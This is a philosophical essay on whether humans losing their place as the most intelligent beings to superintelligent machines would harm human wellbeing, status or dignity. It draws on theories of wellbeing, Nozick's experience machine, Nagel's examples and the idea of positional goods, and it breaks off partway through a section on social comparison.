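# Whether losing cognitive primacy to machines harms human status, dignity and meaning

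## What it means to lose cognitive primacy

Cognitive primacy is the position of being the most intelligent kind of being that one knows of or lives among. Humans have held it for all of recorded history. Other animals run faster, see better in the dark and live longer, but no other species has proved a theorem or drafted a law. Machines may end this primacy, since several technology companies openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Writers disagree about whether losing primacy would be bad in itself or only because of effects such as unemployment, subjection or extinction.

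The definition concerns kinds of being rather than individuals, nearly all of whom have known people cleverer than themselves. It also counts only beings that humans have encountered, so a wiser species in a distant galaxy would not end human cognitive primacy if humans had never met it. Humanity can lose cognitive primacy without anyone becoming less able. *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (2026) treats the human place "at the apex of intelligence" as a long-held assumption and adds its loss to Sigmund Freud's list of blows to human pride.

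### Five losses that people run together

Discussions of machine superiority tend to begin with rank and then turn to other subjects, such as usefulness or danger. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) moves within a sentence from AI that exceeds humans in almost every respect to whether humans will still have a valued role, which is a question about usefulness. *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), by the economics writer Noah Smith, ends with danger, telling readers that they will be "sleeping next to a tiger". *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a study of legal personality, goes directly from superior intellect to the problem of who regulates whom. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement* covers rank, the "driver's seat of history" and a future of idleness in a few lines. Nayef Al-Rodhan's *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*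 begins with the end of human primacy and goes on to the erosion of dignity and the seizure of nuclear command systems.

The debate about cognitive primacy involves at least five different losses. Humans could lose their rank as the most intelligent beings around. They could find that nobody needs their work or judgement any more. They could stop understanding the world they live in, because the explanations have become too complex for them to follow. They could lose control over their own affairs. And they could suffer, through poverty, violence, illness or misery.

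Any of these losses can happen without the others. Power looms put handloom weavers out of work without being intelligent. A country that falls to a dictator loses control of its affairs to a man who may be no smarter than his subjects. Most airline passengers could not explain how a jet engine works, although other humans designed it. A village doctor loses her rank as the best in the district when a far better doctor settles across the valley, but she may keep all her patients.

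The five may still have strong causal links. A being that can out-think humans is better placed to replace or rule them. AI researchers call a worry about this link the gorilla problem, because gorillas' survival now depends on humans, their more intelligent relatives. But if losing rank is bad because it leads to losing control, the harm lies in the loss of control.

### The benign case

Testing whether rank matters by itself requires holding everything else constant. In the benign case, machines surpass humans in intellect, and nobody becomes poorer, sicker, lonelier or less free as a result. In the strictest version, people's work also counts for as much as it did before, and they understand as much of the world. This version needs a contrived example, because a better worker usually displaces a worse one. Suppose that the machines think on the far side of the Moon, for purposes of their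 own. Occasionally they answer a question that no human expert could, which shows people that the machines surpass them, but otherwise they leave the Earth alone.

Nobody expects the future to look like this benign case, but it serves the same purpose as a control in an experiment. Someone dismayed at the thought of superintelligence may be reacting to any of the five losses, and the usual scenarios combine several, which makes it impossible to tell which one is responsible. The difference matters because governments can address poverty with money and, at least in principle, subjection with law and the way engineers build the machines. If the loss of rank is itself a harm, none of these measures would remedy it, and the only remedies are to leave the machines unbuilt or to make humans cleverer. A claim with such demanding consequences should be defensible without appeal to the other losses.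 Starting with the benign case also guards against double counting, where a writer lists the losses of rank, usefulness and control as three separate harms although all the harm comes from losing usefulness and control.

The method has a known weakness. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. If he was right, something harmless in isolation might still make a bad situation worse. For example, being governed by a superior might be more humiliating than being governed by an equal, even if the existence of a superior humiliates nobody. So a finding of "no loss" in the benign case would show only that losing rank is not bad by itself. Rank might still make a difference once people have also lost their usefulness or their freedom. Each of those losses therefore needs to be examined separately, with the difference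 in rank included.

### Four theories of wellbeing

What anyone loses in the benign case depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers call this wellbeing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". Money does not qualify because it is good only for what it buys. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows Derek Parfit's 1984 division of theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective lists. Philosophers often group perfectionism with the objective lists, but it needs separate treatment when the topic is intellect, because intellect is among the capacities that perfectionists value most.

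Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and badly to the extent that it contains pain. On this view, a broken leg is bad for a runner because it hurts and keeps her from runs she would have enjoyed. If it caused no pain and took away no pleasure, a hedonist would not count it as bad for her.

On the desire satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, whether or not she ever feels satisfied. If a mother wants her son to cross a border safely and he does, her life goes better on the standard form of the theory, even if the letter with the news never reaches her. Many defenders count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly, so they do not have to say that a man benefits from drinking something he mistakes for gin.

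Objective list theories hold that certain things, usually friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whatever their attitude to them. On this view, a man who has dropped all his friends and does not miss them still lacks something good. PhilPapers' *Well-Being* describes the main division in the field as between subjective theories, on which something is good for you only if you favour it or would favour it under idealized conditions, and objective theories, which have no such requirement.

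Perfectionism is the view that a life goes well by developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature. If nobody ever teaches a child with an ordinary capacity for reasoning to read or argue, she may grow up contented and want nothing more. A perfectionist will still say that her life went less well than it could have, because she left a central human capacity unused. An objective list can look like a set of items that somebody happened to approve of. Perfectionists give a reason for the items, but they then have to say what human nature is.

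### How far machines had come by December 2026

Mathematics supplies the clearest evidence, because a computer can check a proof regardless of who or what produced it. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first "somewhat famous" problem solved by a language model. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team then found that the computer-checked proof did not match the paper published with it, though the team's leader thinks the checked version does solve the problem. In late October OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills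 theory, and on 10 November five outside physicists said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the right statement and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the project towards a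 promising approach, that Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, and that no human yet fully understands the result.

The best-known test of abstract reasoning is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had already settled a longstanding mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score largely to the test software, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, on 3 September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the reasoning between moves. It needed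 fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The median is a lower standard than the best human performance, and because the score differs by 37 points depending on the software, it measures the model and software together. AI ability is also uneven. Understanding AI raises the possibility of machines that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model in early December, had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

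Forecasts of the next steps in AI range from "it has already happened" to "perhaps never". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here* reports the argument that current language models already have general intelligence, on stronger evidence than people ask of one another. Al-Rodhan, writing in February 2026, gives 2030 to 2035 as the experts' range for human-level AI and cites several prominent figures who expect superintelligence by 2040, alongside sceptics who expect fundamental limits. In mathematics, at least, recent forecasts have erred by being too cautious. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, placed deep conjectures out of reach of a fully autonomous system, though they warned that events might overtake them. Terence Tao guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050, and superforecasters,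 people with strong records at prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. It would be rash to assume that forecasts in every field are too cautious, because a machine can train against a verdict on whether a proof is correct, and much of what people use their minds for has no such verdict.

### Whether "more intelligent" names a single scale

The claim that humans are losing cognitive primacy assumes that we can say what would make a machine more intelligent than a human. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that performing tasks better than humans is not enough. She put this objection to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". To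 Vallor, "superhuman" means having human qualities to a greater degree. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, but more intensely, while a forklift does not qualify just because it can lift more than any person. She argues that AI systems have no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence, and so do not exceed human intelligence. She adds that calling them superhuman is harmful because it leads people to think of themselves as slow machines for completing tasks. Bengio responded by asking whether she thought her brain was a machine. That misses her point, because she grants that the brain may well compute but questions whether performing tasks is all it does.

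Smith disagrees with her, though he does not name her. "Intelligence is as intelligence does," he writes. He concedes that every measure of intelligence is open to dispute and that machines do not think as people do, but he thinks neither point matters. In his view, a machine can outperform people without thinking as they do, just as a submarine can outrun fish without paddling with fins.

Vallor and Smith both compare AI to an aeroplane. Vallor points out that nobody calls an aeroplane superhuman for travelling faster than a runner, while Smith points out that it flies higher and faster than any bird, even though it doesn't flap its wings. They could agree on every fact about aeroplanes, and they nearly agree on the facts about AI, but they could still disagree because they are comparing for different purposes. Smith wants to know what AI can bring about, which is the right question about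 danger or jobs, since a tiger can kill its owner without self-reflection. Vallor wants to know what humans should value in themselves. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against her picture of AI systems as merely returning predictable symbols, but not against her central claim, since a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is not evidence of an inner life. If she is right that the most important parts of being human lie outside task performance, then a machine that outperforms humans at every task has taken away none of those parts. Her position therefore implies, though she does not say so, that what hurts people is the false belief that it has.

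Some critics go further and say that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. They can cite Abigail Desmond and Haslam, who complain in *What is intelligent life* that human minds keep people from seeing how cleverly other creatures solve their problems. But the critics' conclusion is too strong, because some comparisons come out the same however the dimensions are weighted. Suppose a human scores 5 on formal reasoning and 6 on moral judgement, while a machine scores 9 and 4. With equal weights, the machine leads by 13 to 11. If moral judgement counts three times as much, the human leads by 23 to 21. In this case, there is no answer to who is more intelligent until somebody chooses the weights, and the choice expresses what that person cares about. But if the machine improves to 9 and 7, it leads on both dimensions, and so it leads under every choice of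 positive weights. In general, if $m_i \geq h_i$ on every dimension $i$, with strict inequality on at least one, then $\sum w_i m_i > \sum w_i h_i$ for all weights $w_i > 0$. Superintelligence, as defined above, comes close to meeting that condition for intellectual tasks. Whether it would fully meet it depends on whether Vallor's items, including conscious self-reflection and empathy, belong on the list of dimensions.

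A list of the abilities that count towards cognitive primacy is uninformative if it includes only what machines cannot yet do, because humans will then always come out on top. Klowden and Tao recall that people considered skill at chess a good measure of intelligence until engines beat the masters, and then largely dropped it. The empathy and moral wisdom on Vallor's list are at least not late additions, since people prized them long before there were computers.

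Cognitive primacy has many dimensions, so humans can lose it on some and keep it on others. They lost it in code-breaking speed to the British computer Colossus during the Second World War, and later at chess. They have lost it in mathematical proof or are about to. Performance on proofs and puzzle games cannot show whether humans or machines are better at moral judgement, or at knowing what to say to a grieving friend.

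## Whether a loss can harm people who do not suffer from it

In the benign case, a woman who never reads the news could live her whole life without noticing that machines had overtaken humans. Philosophers disagree about whether she could still have lost something. Many of those who think she could not have lost anything rely on the experience requirement, the principle that nothing harms a person unless it affects how her life feels to her. Bramble bases the case for hedonism on this principle in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*. If the principle is correct, losing cognitive primacy harms only the people who feel worse because of it.

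The requirement allows for more harms than the saying "what you don't know can't hurt you" does. Asbestos harms a worker who does not know he is breathing it in, because years later he will be short of breath. A painless event can also harm someone by taking away pleasures he would otherwise have felt. The requirement excludes only supposed harms that make no difference to how the person's life feels at any time. If humans' loss of rank harms someone who never hears of it, or who hears and does not care, it would have to be a harm of that sort.

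### The experience machine

The most famous argument against the requirement comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences in advance, but once inside she believes they are real. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in for life. He thought they would want to actually do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in touch with a reality that nobody had constructed for them. If they are right to refuse, something matters besides how life feels. In 1989 he added that few parents would wish for their child a happy life in which the critics who praise his art snicker behind his back, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him, even if he never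 finds out.

Most people refuse the machine. Weijers's (2013) *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* reports that 66 of 79 students preferred reality when given Nozick's scenario. But their reasons may not be the ones Nozick had in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

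In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in an experience machine, and whether they would want to unplug. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should want to leave this one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87% preferred to stay when their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50% when they were really millionaires in Monaco. In another version, De Brigard told the students only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, and 59% preferred to stay.

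De Brigard attributes people's refusal of Nozick's machine to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) illustrates the bias with an experiment in which researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a free swap. Only about 10% swapped, although chance should have given many students the reward they liked less. De Brigard still defends this explanation, along with risk aversion, in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025).

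His study was small, with about 24 students for each version, so the 50% could easily have been 30% or 70% in a larger group. The philosopher Basil Smith proposed a rival explanation in 2011. People who unplugged would lose their friends and family, and wanting to keep them is not irrational. *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), a later survey by Weijers, supports Smith. It found that 42% of 140 people thought it best for themselves to enter a machine offering a more enjoyable life. The figure rose to 68% among another 101 people, who were told that everyone close to them had already gone into machines of their own. So part of the apparent preference for reality is attachment to particular people.

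In all these studies, one option offers more pleasure than the other, so someone could value reality and still choose the machine because they value pleasure more. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy. He described a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in each condition, and asked 81 people which life Boris should choose for his own sake. Seventy-three chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result badly compromised because Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A larger problem is that choosing reality in this version means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. Rowland's result is good evidence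 that people think unfelt facts might matter to a life, but it provides little evidence of how much.

Even if Nozick is right, his argument does not directly support the view that losing primacy is a harm. Plugging in cuts a person off from the world, whereas a novelist in the benign case really writes her novel and has her friends. De Brigard's results on status quo bias may matter more. Humans have always been the most intelligent beings they knew of, so this bias would make them reluctant to give up that position whether or not it was worth anything.

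### The betrayed man and the contented infant

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, attacks the experience requirement with an everyday example. Suppose that a man's friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, and he never suffers as a result. The experience requirement implies that he has had no misfortune. Nagel thinks that the betrayal may already be bad for the man, which would explain why finding out would hurt him. A defender of the requirement will instead say that betrayal is bad because it hurts people when they find out.

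Nagel's second case concerns intelligence more directly. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all the desires he has left. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune, above all for the man himself. Yet he does not mind, and nobody pitied him when he was in much the same condition at three months old. Nagel answers that we should look beyond his present condition to the man he was and the man he could be now. In Nagel's view, what happens to people includes what happens to their hopes and possibilities, so we often need to know someone's history before we can tell whether he has been unlucky.

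Hedonists can explain part of this, since the man has presumably lost years of adult pleasures. To test the experience requirement, we have to suppose that the custodian keeps him at least as happy as he would have been without the injury. I think most people would still pity him, and if they are right to, an intellectual loss can seriously harm someone who does not feel it.

### Comparing two lives

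A common definition of harm makes Nagel's comparison explicit. On the counterfactual comparative account, which *A Simple Analysis of Harm* counts among the two most prominent accounts, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Let $W_S$ be the lifetime wellbeing of a person $S$. The harm that an event $e$ does to her is

$$H_S(e) = W_S(\text{without } e) - W_S(\text{with } e),$$

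and $e$ harms her if $H_S(e) > 0$. If a woman dies at 50 who would otherwise have lived to 80, with one unit of wellbeing a year, her death costs her 30 units. The calculation does not require any moment at which she suffers from being dead. Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, rejects the account but grants that it handles deprivations such as death well.

The formula has some known problems. If an aunt considers giving her nephew a car but decides against it, he is worse off than if she had given it to him, but it sounds wrong to say that she harmed him. The formula also gives odd results when something else would have caused the same loss. If one company builds superintelligence a week before its rival would have, hardly anyone's life would have gone differently without the first company, so the formula implies that the company harmed hardly anyone. To avoid this second problem, let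 $e$ be the whole event of machines overtaking humans, whoever builds them.

Whether $e$ harms anyone in the benign case depends on what $W$ includes. According to hedonism, a person who never minds the loss has the same wellbeing with or without it, so $H_S(e) = 0$. Someone who grieves over the loss has lower wellbeing, but a convincing hoax about superintelligent machines would cause her the same grief while humans still had cognitive primacy, so the harm comes from her belief rather than the loss itself.

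The objective list theory has similar implications on the usual lists. People in the benign case have the same friends as before and know at least as much. Their achievements might be worth less if a machine could have done the same things in a second, but that claim needs support from a theory of achievement. Mere rank is not one of the usual items, and someone who adds it needs a reason. There is no loss under perfectionism either, since a person who reasons well does not reason worse when a machine on the Moon reasons better. Of the four theories, only desire satisfaction straightforwardly allows harm without suffering, because people may want humans to be first.

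### Losing a comparison without losing a capacity

Nagel's injured man shows why this is a problem. Before the injury he could read, argue and make plans, and afterwards he can do none of these things, so there is a wide gap between the man he is and the man he could have been. An engineer in the benign case can still do everything she could do before machines overtook her. She has the same mind, work and friends as she would have had without the machines, and only her standing relative to them has changed.

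People often undergo changes like this, as a father does when his son outgrows him. Peter Geach called them "mere Cambridge changes", since they make a new statement true of someone without altering anything in him. Kagan (1992), in *The limits of well-being*, argues that no such change can ultimately benefit a person, because a benefit has to make a difference in the person herself. If he is right, rank cannot matter to wellbeing in itself. But his principle also implies that the betrayed man has lost nothing as long as he doesn't know about the betrayal, which many people will find harder to accept than the claim that rank doesn't matter.

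The case against rank does not need a principle that strong. Nagel believes that some misfortunes are irreducibly relational, and we can agree with him about betrayal without agreeing that every unfavourable comparison is a misfortune. The betrayed man has built part of his life on trust in his friends, and they have broken that relationship and despise him in particular. The machines on the far side of the Moon have no relationship with the engineer, have broken no promise to her, and may not know that she exists.

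A defender of rank could appeal instead to Nagel's point about history. We pity the injured man and not the three-month-old because only the man has declined, and humanity would be declining too. Nozick similarly thinks that most people would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness even if the total were the same, and would give up some happiness to get it. But these arguments depend on a decline in something that already matters, which is happiness in Nozick's case and reason in the injured man's. Applying them to rank assumes that rank is worth having, which is what the defender was trying to show.

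Nagel also asks whether a limitation that is normal for a species can be a misfortune. He says blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for humans if nobody had ever been able to see. But he ends up doubting that normality matters in the case of death, since living longer could be good even though everyone dies. It may also be a misfortune that humans cannot think much better than they do. If so, it was already one in ancient Athens, and building a cleverer machine would not make it worse.

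### Superiors whom nobody knew about

Suppose that astronomers detect signals from a civilization in a distant galaxy. The signals contain proofs far beyond anything on Earth, and they show that these beings were already much more intelligent than we are when our ancestors were fish. The beings can never reach us and have no interest in us. Because cognitive primacy is judged only against known beings, humans held it until the day of the discovery. What do humans lose that day?

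If astronomers discovered more intelligent beings in another galaxy, humans would lose a false belief and perhaps some pride, but it is harder to see what else they would lose. If the valuable thing was being the most intelligent, humans never had it, so the discovery could not take it away. A defender of the value of primacy could reply that the discovery is upsetting because it reveals something that was bad all along, as in Nagel's account of betrayal. But this would mean that the existence of those beings made every human life in history go slightly worse. It is very hard to believe that Aristotle, for example, would have had a better life if they had been less intelligent.

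If the valuable thing was being first as far as anyone knew, then ignorance is part of what was valuable. The astronomers could then benefit everybody by destroying the signals before telling anyone. This might be kind if the news would cause misery, but we have already set misery aside. The defender would have to say that even cheerful and incurious people are better off if nobody makes the discovery.

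She might answer that only nearby superiors count, so machines on Earth can take away something that distant aliens cannot. This fits ordinary reactions, since people compare themselves with their neighbours far more than with strangers. But the obvious reasons why distance would matter are that nearby superiors can take our jobs, give us orders or make us feel small. These are good reasons to care about having them nearby, but they concern usefulness, control and suffering, and in the benign case machines do none of these things. Without these effects, moving the superior beings from another galaxy to the Moon does not seem to make anyone's life worse.

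The one real difference between the two cases is that the aliens were always ahead, whereas machines would overtake humans at a particular time. Humans on Earth would therefore lose a position they had really held. This gives the comparative account an event to assess, but no reason to think that wellbeing is lower afterwards than it would have been otherwise.

### Wanting humans to be first

On the standard desire theory, a person's life goes worse when the world does not match what they want. If a man wants humans to remain the most intelligent beings on Earth and they do not, he is harmed even if he never finds out, just as the mother at the border is harmed even if she never receives the letter.

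People want many things that have little to do with their own lives, which is a problem for the theory that the fulfilment of any desire makes a person's life go better. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. On this unrestricted theory, the cure makes Parfit's life go better. He finds that implausible and rejects the theory.

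He contrasts it with the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about her own life but still allows for unfelt harms. If I strongly want not to be deceived, being deceived is worse for me even if I never suspect it. On this theory, Nozick's deceived artist and Nagel's betrayed man are both worse off, as most people would say.

For most people, wanting humans to be first looks more like Parfit's concern for the stranger than a desire about their own lives. It is a wish about a species of eight billion and about what machines can do, and it can be fulfilled without affecting anything the person does or cares for from day to day. Being human is not enough to make the wish about her own life. She is also a mammal, and it would be strange if her life went better whenever mammals did well against birds. The group's position would have to play some part in how she lives, as a club's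 results do for a supporter who has organized forty years of weekends around its matches. A few people may relate to human intelligence in that way. The Success Theory could count the loss of primacy as a harm to them, but it would not follow that everyone else had lost anything.

This theory has two further problems. People may want humans to be first because they think it will keep humans safe, employed or in charge. The benign case guarantees safety, work and freedom by other means, so these people still get what they wanted primacy for. Second, an engineer who has spent her career hoping that machines will overtake humans gets what she wants when they do. If the theory counts this as a harm to her neighbour, who wanted humans to stay first, it must also count it as a benefit to her. Whether humanity as a whole loses would then depend on how many people want each outcome, and how strongly.

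### Better off and second

In the cases so far, the machines have had no effect on people's lives. In more realistic cases, people would gain benefits as well as fall in rank, so we can ask how much rank is worth. Suppose that world A has no superintelligent machines. In world B, machines are far more intelligent than people, but they have taught people to reason better and have cured many of their diseases. Let $v$ be the value, if any, that ranking first adds to each person's life, apart from all its effects.

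| World | Human intellect | Machine intellect | Wellbeing apart from rank | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no superior machines | 100 | 50 | 70 | $70 + v$ |
| B: machines far ahead | 120 | 1,000 | 80 | $80$ |
| C: machines made duller | 120 | 90 | 80 | $80 + v$ |

Humans in world B are cleverer and healthier than humans in world A, but they have fallen from first place to second. World A is better for them only if $v$ is greater than 10. Somebody who prefers A therefore has to believe that being ahead is worth giving up the cures and the extra understanding.

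World C tests whether $v$ is greater than zero. It begins as world B, but after the machines have passed on everything useful, someone damages them. Humans keep their 120 points of intellect and all their cures, understand no more than before, and do not know that anything has happened. Yet if rank is good for its own sake, the sabotage has improved every human life by $v$.

This is a version of the levelling-down objection, which philosophers usually direct at people who value equality for its own sake. If half of a population is blind, we could make everyone equal by blinding the other half. Such an egalitarian has to say that the result would be better in one respect, although it would be better for nobody and terrible for many. Parfit, who named the objection, thought it had great force. An egalitarian can at least reply that inequality is unfair. The defender of rank has more trouble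 making that reply, because it is hard to see what would be unfair about a machine proving a theorem on the Moon. She also wants something less generous than equality, since she wants the others to rank lower.

If she claims that a world with humans on top is better even though it is better for no human, she faces the objection in full and is no longer talking about harm to people. If she claims instead that each human gains $v$, she can deny that the improvement is better for nobody, but she has to accept that an act of sabotage that nobody notices benefits eight billion people. If $v$ is 0.01 and we sum wellbeing across people, the total benefit is 80 million units, as much as a million whole lives in world B. She would then have to count the secret sabotage as an achievement on that scale, or explain why such small benefits do not add up.

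### What a defender still has to show

The cases of the betrayed man and the injured adult remain good evidence against the experience requirement despite the surveys, so an unfelt loss may still be harmful. But rejecting the requirement does not show that losing primacy is a harm in itself. Someone who thinks it is also has to identify what connects the rank of the species to an individual life, as trust connects the betrayed man to his friends. It is not enough to say that people compete for rank and value it, as they do with other positional goods, without explaining why they are right to value it in this case.

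She also needs a judgement that does not depend on what people are used to. Asking people today whether they want humans to stay first favours her, because humans are already first, while asking them to imagine that cleverer machines have always existed favours her opponent, for the same reason that De Brigard's students may have wanted to stay in their machine. A fairer test would adapt the case of Boris. It would describe a remote colony that has spent half its history alongside superior machines and half without them, and whose people have been equally healthy, free, useful and happy throughout. If most respondents thought that the colonists should choose to be first, that would be some evidence that rank matters. Since the colonists give up nothing to be first in this case, respondents should then say how many years of healthy life each colonist ought to give up for it.

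## Being the most intelligent as a form of status

Status, meaning rank that brings esteem, is the most natural link between the rank of the species and the life of a single person. A chess champion has status because people who follow chess admire the best player, whereas the tallest tree in a forest has a rank but no status. If humans have always been the most intelligent creatures around, then every human has shared in a distinction that humans may soon lose to machines.

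The argument relies on the idea of a positional good, a good whose worth to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Fred Hirsch, the economist who introduced the term in 1976, compared competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A warm coat is not positional, because it keeps its owner just as warm when her neighbours buy coats too. A degree partly is, because it helps her less in the job market once every other applicant has one. For intelligence, the argument goes like this:

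1. Intelligence is partly a positional good, so some of its value to people comes from having more of it than others.
2. Humans have more of it than any other beings they know of.
3. Machines will have more of it than humans.
4. So humans will lose some of the value that their intelligence has had for them.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway used a 1998 survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to test whether people care about their position relative to others. Each question offered a choice between two imaginary societies with the same prices. In one you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000, and in the other you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half of the respondents chose the smaller income that put them ahead. The question about intelligence offered a choice between an IQ of 110 where others average 90 and an IQ of 130 where others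 average 150. Respondents cared most about their position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their position in holiday time. Later surveys have also found that people care relatively strongly about their position in intelligence.

*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* disputes what such surveys prove, arguing that the answers depend on how researchers construct the questions and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income than in relative income. People may also answer the IQ question with their careers in mind. Someone with an IQ of 130 among people who average 150 would struggle to get into a university or win a promotion, so she might choose the lower score. That would make intelligence positional, but only because people compete for a limited number of places, and in the benign case machines don't take any of those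 places.

More seriously, the survey compares people with other people, while the argument needs a comparison between humans and machines. Suppose that $m$ machines outrank every human. A person in place $k$ moves to place $k + m$, but the order among humans stays the same. With a million machines, the median person moves from about place 4,000,000,000 to place 4,001,000,000, and the best human mathematician moves from first place to place 1,000,001. If rank matters in this way, nearly all the loss falls on a few people at the top. Even they lose status only if they or their admirers rank machines and humans together.

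### Freud's three blows and Safranski's fourth

Pride in the species could supply the missing connection. In a 1917 essay, Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt three blows to humanity's self-love. As a column in Mint recounts, Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin gave humans the same ancestors as apes, and Freud argued that the ego "is not master in its own house". His word for such a blow, *Kränkung*, means something between an affront and a humiliation.

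In *Die vierte Kränkung* ("The Fourth Blow", 2026), the German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski argues that AI is another blow to human pride. He argues that intelligence can no longer be what makes humans special, because machines made of dead matter will outdo them in many or all intellectual fields. He finds this especially humiliating because humans built the machines. But having built them could equally be a reason for pride. Boyd, in *Offloading Ourselves*, asks whether turning sand into machines that begin to surpass us should exalt us or humble us. People do not usually think less of a violin maker because she cannot sing as sweetly as her violins.

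It is hard to name anyone who was worse off because Copernicus argued that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe. The centre carried little honour in the cosmology that medieval Europe took from Aristotle, in which heavy, perishable matter collected there, far below the perfect heavens. Galileo presented the Earth's new place among the planets as a promotion. Freud counted his own psychoanalysis as another blow to human self-love, yet patients paid for it as a medical treatment in the hope of feeling better.

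Darwin's theory did seriously harm some people. Schneider's *Humanity without superiority* describes how English country parsons in the nineteenth century published popular books that treated the intricacy of nature as proof that God had made it directly. When Darwin offered another explanation, many readers lost their faith. Schneider adds that this was uncommon among people who had never accepted the parsons' account of creation. The harm depended on how much people's faith relied on one theory about their origins.

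The comparison with Copernicus and Darwin is imperfect because they showed that humans had never held the position they claimed, while machines would end a position that humans really did hold. Hardly anyone now minds orbiting the Sun, but this proves little, since people also get used to real losses. The precedents do show that a blow to humanity's pride can leave people's work, friendships and health as they were, and that the distress can disappear within a few generations even though the fact that caused it remains.

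Safranski is optimistic. He thinks the first three blows elevated humans rather than abasing them, and that the mistake afterwards was to make intelligence the source of human distinction. He gives that role to spirit (*Geist*), meaning an inner life of suffering, hope and fear. The Mint columnist objects that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious, although nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule it out. Safranski's solution also leaves the original difficulty in place, because it replaces one claim to superiority with another. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr already include consciousness and freedom among the things a fourth humiliation might threaten, though they treat that humiliation as hypothetical. Schneider cites Augustine's warning against tying one's faith to a private reading of Genesis that a new fact might refute. He thinks people take the same risk when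 they base human value on any kind of superiority.

### Whom people compare themselves with

In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people judge their abilities mainly by comparison with others whose abilities are close to their own. A club runner, for example, wants to know whether she can beat the woman who finished just ahead of her last week, not whether she can beat a car. Being slower than cars did not stop people from taking up recreational running, which became a mass pastime in the 1970s, when most American households already had a car.

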